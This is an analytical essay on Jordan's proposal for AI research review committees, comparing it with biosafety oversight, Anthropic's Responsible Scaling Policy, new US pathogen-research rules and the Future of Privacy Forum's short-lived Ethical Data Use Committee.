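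Finally, biosafety committees mostly oversee laboratories, while Jordan's top two rows are largely about deployment. A biologist can usually contain a dangerous organism during an experiment, but an AI company may do its greatest harm by selling a finished product. Jordan's committee would therefore have to rule on product launches, and the biosafety model offers little guidance on those.

These objections count against Jordan's four groups, which look more precise than they are, but not against the general idea of matching scrutiny to risk.

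### AI Safety Levels

In September 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced AI Safety Levels, a graded system modeled on biosafety levels. Jordan had wanted someone to adapt the same model for AI research. The common source is enough to explain the resemblance without supposing that she influenced the company.

Biologists classify organisms by risk group and the precautions for handling them by biosafety level. Jordan called for AI versions of both but wrote only the risk groups. Anthropic at first used its AI Safety Levels for both models and safeguards. In October 2024 it limited them to safeguards, which made them closer to biosafety levels, and wrote separate capability thresholds to decide when a model needed stronger safeguards.

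The levels then lost much of their importance. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define tests for each new level in advance, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, uses the levels only to describe protections for existing models. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" for more capable future models. It now prefers to ask what a developer must argue to show that the risk is low, and which kinds of attacker the argument should cover.

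The thresholds in the current policy concern very different dangers from Jordan's:

- helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts whom a team would need to develop new weapons of this kind;
- being in a position to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely;
- automating or greatly speeding up research in fields such as AI itself.

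A companion chatbot that made its users dependent would not cross any of them. A model that helped with bioweapons would cross at least one, but it would clearly fit one of Jordan's risk groups only if the committee treated it as a threat to human welfare.

Anthropic's experience is evidence against fixed categories. It published nine versions of the policy in less than three years, and federal regulators could hardly revise a rule that often. In 2024 it also relaxed a requirement for a sixfold safety margin between a model and the next danger threshold, because the science of model testing wasn't precise enough to support that figure. But a company that writes its own rules has an interest in keeping them flexible, so its judgment that fixed lists don't work is not neutral.

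The policy also weakens the comparison with scientists who started their own oversight. The previous major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and declined to commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Biologists, by contrast, managed to pause together in 1974. Anthropic now thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. This is close to what Jordan wanted from an F-AIRC, except that it relies on case-by-case arguments instead of risk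 groups.

### Biosafety oversight since 2019

NExTRAC, the national committee that Jordan used as a model, no longer exists. Under its charter, included in NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*, it was to advise the agency's director on emerging biotechnologies and meet about twice a year. It produced reports on gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population) and data science, among other subjects. It last met in September 2025. At that meeting, the NIH director praised the committee's plan for involving communities in research, according to a news story that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted.

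NIH is also replacing the guidelines from which Jordan took her six levels. It released a draft in August 2026, took comments until October 19 and planned to publish the final policy in the fall. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research. In a comparison of the old and new rules, NIH (2026) listed several changes that bear on Jordan's design:

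- Institutions would submit an assurance, valid for four years once NIH approved it, instead of registering their committees. Jordan had to borrow this feature from IRBs because biosafety committees lacked it.
- One or more members could approve some lower-risk experiments on behalf of the whole committee, which the current guidelines forbid.
- Institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website.

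Federal review of individual projects is returning for the most dangerous biology. In July, the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaced the dual-use policies that Jordan had drawn on. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. These are essentially the effects Jordan listed in 2019. Research that might have such results must go to a single independent review body, which should normally make a recommendation to the funding agency within 90 days. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, reported that agencies had 90 days from the policy's release to set up the body.

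This system is stricter than Jordan's in ways that would help with her unresolved cases. Institutions need a local review group of at least five experts without conflicts of interest. Researchers have to keep reassessing their work, and if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. A comparable rule for AI would cover a model that turned out to be more capable than its developers expected. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

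The policy also moves away from the clear lists that attracted Jordan to biosafety. It applies to biological agents in general and relies on experts to judge what could go wrong. Reactions were mixed, and even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would make the rules more complicated, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Regulators in biology thus have some of the same trouble defining risk that an AIRC would.

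The policy does not restrict most purely computational work. Researchers are not prohibited from developing biological software, or from using it to design new agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns is involved. The funding rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent designed through such work. Until then, the government's main response is an interagency group that will monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

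## Data and privacy, and how the report was received

Jordan wrote almost nothing about privacy in the report, although its publisher, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), specializes in it. The word occurs only in the title of a Ryan Calo chapter in her bibliography and in FPF's description of itself at the back. Her risk groups don't mention privacy, and her committee would need experts in AI design but no specialist in data protection. The protocol form would cover network access and cybersecurity, but not where a project's data came from, whether the people in the data had agreed to its use, or how long the researchers would keep it.

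Jordan knew that IRBs ask researchers how they will handle their subjects' data, but her form retains only a plan for sharing results. This omission is strange because the committee's remit expressly includes big data. Cybersecurity can stop outsiders from stealing records, but it can't stop a company that lawfully holds them from using them in ways its customers never expected.

Jordan may have assumed that IRBs would continue to oversee personal data, since she wanted the two committees to work together. But IRBs don't see most of the data that AI researchers use, so this would not be a sensible division of labor.

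Jordan expected companies to worry that a public registry of projects would expose algorithms or data they protect as trade secrets. She answered that drug companies already register their trials without giving up their proprietary interests. The comparison works for basic facts such as a project's location, length and funding, but less well for training data. A drug company can usually patent a compound before testing it on people, while an AI developer may depend on rivals not knowing what it trained on. People who suspected that their own photos were in a training set would most want to look up the source of the data, but Jordan doesn't say whether the registry would list it.

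### Photos that companies already had

A few months before Jordan's paper came out, NBC reported that the photo app Ever had used its customers' pictures to train a facial recognition system. NBC had earlier reported that IBM used photos from the sharing site Flickr to build a diverse data set meant to make facial recognition fairer. Kaye, who described both stories, noted that AI researchers in universities and companies scrape public data so routinely that neither project may have raised concerns inside the companies.

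As company projects, both would ordinarily have fallen outside the Common Rule unless federal money was involved. A university IRB might not have looked closely either. Jordan explained why in *Research Using Secondary Data*, a guest post on the blog of PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics. Secondary data are data first collected for another purpose. The 2018 revision of the Common Rule exempts research on them if the information is publicly available, or if the investigator records it so that nobody can readily identify the subjects and doesn't contact or re-identify them. A federally funded laboratory that downloaded the same Flickr photos could probably have claimed the first exemption.

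Jordan showed that both exemptions are hard to apply. She asked whether data count as public if researchers need special software to open them, must log in to a service, or must email the owner for permission. Promises of anonymity are also weaker than they used to be, because machine learning and combining data sets make it easier to identify people. She thought the greatest risks to participants, and the greatest benefits, might now come from secondary data.

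The committee she designed in 2019 would have done little better with the photos. Her surveillance rule might have covered Ever's system if its makers had built it to watch people, but even then nothing on the form would have prompted anyone to ask whose faces were in the training data. IBM's project would have been harder to catch, because it produced a data set meant to make other systems fairer. That doesn't obviously interfere with anyone's decisions, so a committee could easily have put the project in the lowest risk group. The form's questions are about people who interact with a system, and the people in the photos would not have interacted with one.

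In her 2021 article on soft law, Jordan wrote that researchers who build a data set to test a new algorithm risk harming the dignity of the people in it before any AI research starts. Reusing an existing data set with new software can also expose private information if the software leaks. She asked where a risk-based review should begin, but did not answer.

This is a serious problem for her 2019 design, because even its strictest review begins with a proposed AI project. If one team collects the photos and another trains a model on them a year later, the committee may not learn of the data until it is too late to ask the people in the photos. To avoid this, the committee would have to treat building a data set as a project in its own right.

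### FPF's earlier work on data research

Jordan names no workshops that informed her paper, but she ends by calling for workshops on who should be accountable for harm from AI research and what role international bodies should play. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) held a symposium in 2015 on a related subject, the ethics of research on large data sets. The symposium was part of a project called "Beyond IRBs", which the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the National Science Foundation supported, according to FPF's *Supporting Responsible Research and Data Protection*.

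*Beyond IRBs*, Tene and Polonetsky's paper for the symposium, explained why the Belmont principles fit such research badly. Respect for persons depends on informed consent, which researchers can obtain from the volunteers in a clinical trial but not from the millions of people in a database. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh harms against benefits, yet people disagree about what a privacy harm is. Some count only financial loss, while others regard any collection of data as an affront to dignity. The AI version of the Belmont Report that Jordan wanted would have to settle this disagreement or leave it to each committee.

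Tene and Polonetsky, who both worked at FPF, thought federal funding was an arbitrary basis for requiring review. They wanted some kind of review for company research too, but accepted that a board couldn't second-guess every business decision. They asked, for instance, when A/B testing (showing customers two versions of something to see which works better) becomes research on human subjects. They also expected companies to have trouble copying the independence of a university IRB, whose members include tenured professors and whose decisions nobody can appeal. Citing Curtis Naser, another contributor to the symposium, they warned that a board without the power of an IRB "becomes merely advisory".

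FPF was working on review of company data well before it published Jordan's report. Kaye reported that by mid-2019 FPF had also begun a two-year project to define what such a review should involve, but had not yet decided whether to use a board, a community group or outside experts.

### The grant and the Northeastern guide

After Jordan's paper came out, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) announced a grant from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The grant was to set up an independent pool of reviewers to vet projects in which companies share personal data with academics. FPF offered Jordan's design as one model for the task, but said that no existing model matched the problem exactly. It also acknowledged that companies had legitimate worries about showing trade secrets to outside reviewers. Jordan had discussed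 trade secrets only in connection with the public registry.

The other model in the announcement was Northeastern University's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*, the 2019 guide by Sandler, Basl and Tiell that Jordan had credited as preliminary work. They go through the choices an organization has to make about a committee's purpose, values, members, powers and procedures, but recommend no single type of committee. Their sample committee on data use has nine members, including a consumer advocate, an information ethicist and an expert on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

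They are also much more specific than Jordan about what a committee should ask. For projects that mainly raise questions about data, they suggest that the team explain:

- how it collects and stores the data, and with what safeguards;
- how it will handle sensitive data and, where applicable, make data anonymous;
- what it will use the data for, and exactly who will have access;
- what will prevent anyone from using the data in other projects without review.

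The last question applies directly to what Ever did. Sandler, Basl and Tiell also suggest that an organization might require review whenever a project involves facial recognition or uses data for a purpose other than the original one. Either rule would have required review of both Ever's and IBM's projects.

But the company would have to adopt the rule first. The guide lets each organization decide which projects need review and whether the committee can stop them or only advise. Jordan's design backs the committee with legal authority but includes hardly any questions about data. An AIRC could add the guide's questions to its form without changing anything else, and this would supply much of what Jordan left out.

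### The Ethical Data Use Committee

FPF used the grant to design the Ethical Data Use Committee (EDUC). In Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Ethical Data Use Committee will Support Research*, it offered companies and their research partners "ethics review as a service", with Jordan as the person to contact. In her PRIM&R post, she listed three uses of data that the committee would review:

- sharing company data with researchers who want to produce generalizable knowledge;
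- training AI on secondary data;
- using company or academic data to develop products or processes that raise new ethical concerns.

FPF planned to recruit academic researchers, ethicists, technologists, privacy professionals and lawyers, who would serve fixed terms and receive training in data protection, AI and applied ethics. They would try to reach a consensus on how well a project met eleven principles, including privacy and confidentiality as well as the three principles of the Belmont Report.

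The EDUC gave privacy the place it lacked in the 2019 design but kept little of what was distinctive about that design. FPF's descriptions of the EDUC mention no risk groups, no committee at each institution, no federal body for the most dangerous projects and no member to speak for AI. The two committees mainly share expert review of protocols before the work starts, which IRBs had done for decades. If FPF didn't build an AIRC even with Jordan on its staff, the paper's practical influence there was probably slight.

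The EDUC could only make recommendations, so it was the kind of advisory body that Tene and Polonetsky had warned about. It also depended on companies to request reviews. Training a facial recognition system on customers' photos fell within its scope, but a company that saw nothing unusual in the practice would have had no reason to request one. In April 2019, Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced a stronger model in the DETOUR Act, which Kaye described. It would have required online companies with at least 100 million users to set up boards that could reject behavioral or psychological research on those users. However, the bill might not have covered training a facial recognition system on customers' photos, since that is not a psychological study.

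State law was a better source of work for the EDUC. Jordan wrote that states from Virginia to Colorado had passed privacy bills requiring an ethics board or similar committee to review research on secondary data, which IRBs were poorly placed to do. FPF had encouraged such rules, and says it shared model language with lawmakers in California, Washington and Virginia that called for an independent body to approve, monitor and govern the research. But the EDUC had no power to approve anything, so under a law with that wording, a researcher could have followed all its advice and still needed another committee's permission.

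### What became of it

It is unclear when the EDUC started, or whether it ever fully did. Early in 2021, FPF was "preparing to launch" it. The announcement that the committee "has launched" came no earlier than mid-April, judging by the order of posts on FPF's website. But in the same announcement, FPF invited companies to a final round of pilot testing and asked for candidates for the first term of membership. In *Blog Summary*, a later post about Jordan's PRIM&R article, FPF wrote that it would launch the committee soon. Her article mentions Colorado's privacy bill, which legislators passed in June 2021, so the committee was probably not yet fully operating that summer.

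The pilot was free and confidential for companies and researchers who gave feedback. FPF implied that later users would pay. No list of members, completed review or notice of closure has been found. The program pages of FPF's *2021 Annual Report* (2022) describe an award for responsible data sharing and four dinner discussions on the subject, but not the EDUC. The Sloan Foundation's *FPF Education and Innovation Foundation* (2021) says that a 2021 grant of $385,292 for Jordan's work at FPF paid for the award, examples of useful data sharing and a tracker of legislation. It doesn't mention the committee either. In August 2026, FPF's research page still featured the Schmidt Futures announcement, with an introduction that referred to "ethical review structures" without naming the EDUC.

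The most likely explanation is that the committee never got far beyond testing. It may have reviewed a few projects in the pilot without the public knowing, because the reviews would have been confidential. By contrast, Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had published the operating principles and members' names of its own AI ethics board, and promised to distribute any reports the board produced. Confidentiality probably made FPF's offer more attractive to nervous companies, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether the reviews changed anything.

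Others were still trying to fill the same gap years later. In December 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked for comments on ethical guidelines for research with "pervasive data", meaning data about people gathered through online services. A council at George Washington University took up the question in early 2025. Its work led to *Ethical Use of Pervasive Data for Research*, a July 2025 white paper from the Institute for Data Democracy and Politics on what universities and civil society could do.

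### Who took up Jordan's ideas

The 2019 paper seems to have drawn little response. Its clearest known use is in the grant announcement, where the Future of Privacy Forum, its publisher, recommended it as a model, although the Forum then built something different.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists a different 2019 paper by Jordan, "Designing Artificial Intelligence Review Boards", in its playbook of suggestions for managing AI risk. This conference paper on risk metrics is one of seven references under the advice on choosing methods of measurement in *Measure*, the part of the playbook on measuring risk, and NIST doesn't discuss it. The two titles are similar enough that anyone counting citations should check which paper an author means. NIST also advises companies to involve independent assessors, or internal experts who didn't build the system, in regular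 assessments, which a company could do without setting up anything like an AIRC.

The editors of the magazine issue that carried Jordan's 2021 article responded to it more directly. In the *Guest Editors' Introduction* (2021), they wrote that she raised important matters. They also took her argument further, asking: if academic researchers have to go through IRBs, how much more review does society need for a technology that companies release to millions of people? They wanted someone to decide on a form of approval beyond a company's internal controls, but did not propose one. Their question supports Jordan's doubts about voluntary review.

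Other contributors to the issue trusted soft law more. Walter Johnson and Diana Bowman saw standards as the future of international AI governance because many parties help write them, which helps make them legitimate. Jordan had made a similar suggestion in 2019, that ISO or IEEE might set the standards for ethical review. Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley wanted binding law for the government's use of facial recognition, but preferred soft law for companies because commercial uses keep changing. Under that approach, only voluntary rules about customers' photos would have applied to a company in Ever's position, and Jordan doubted that such rules would be enough.
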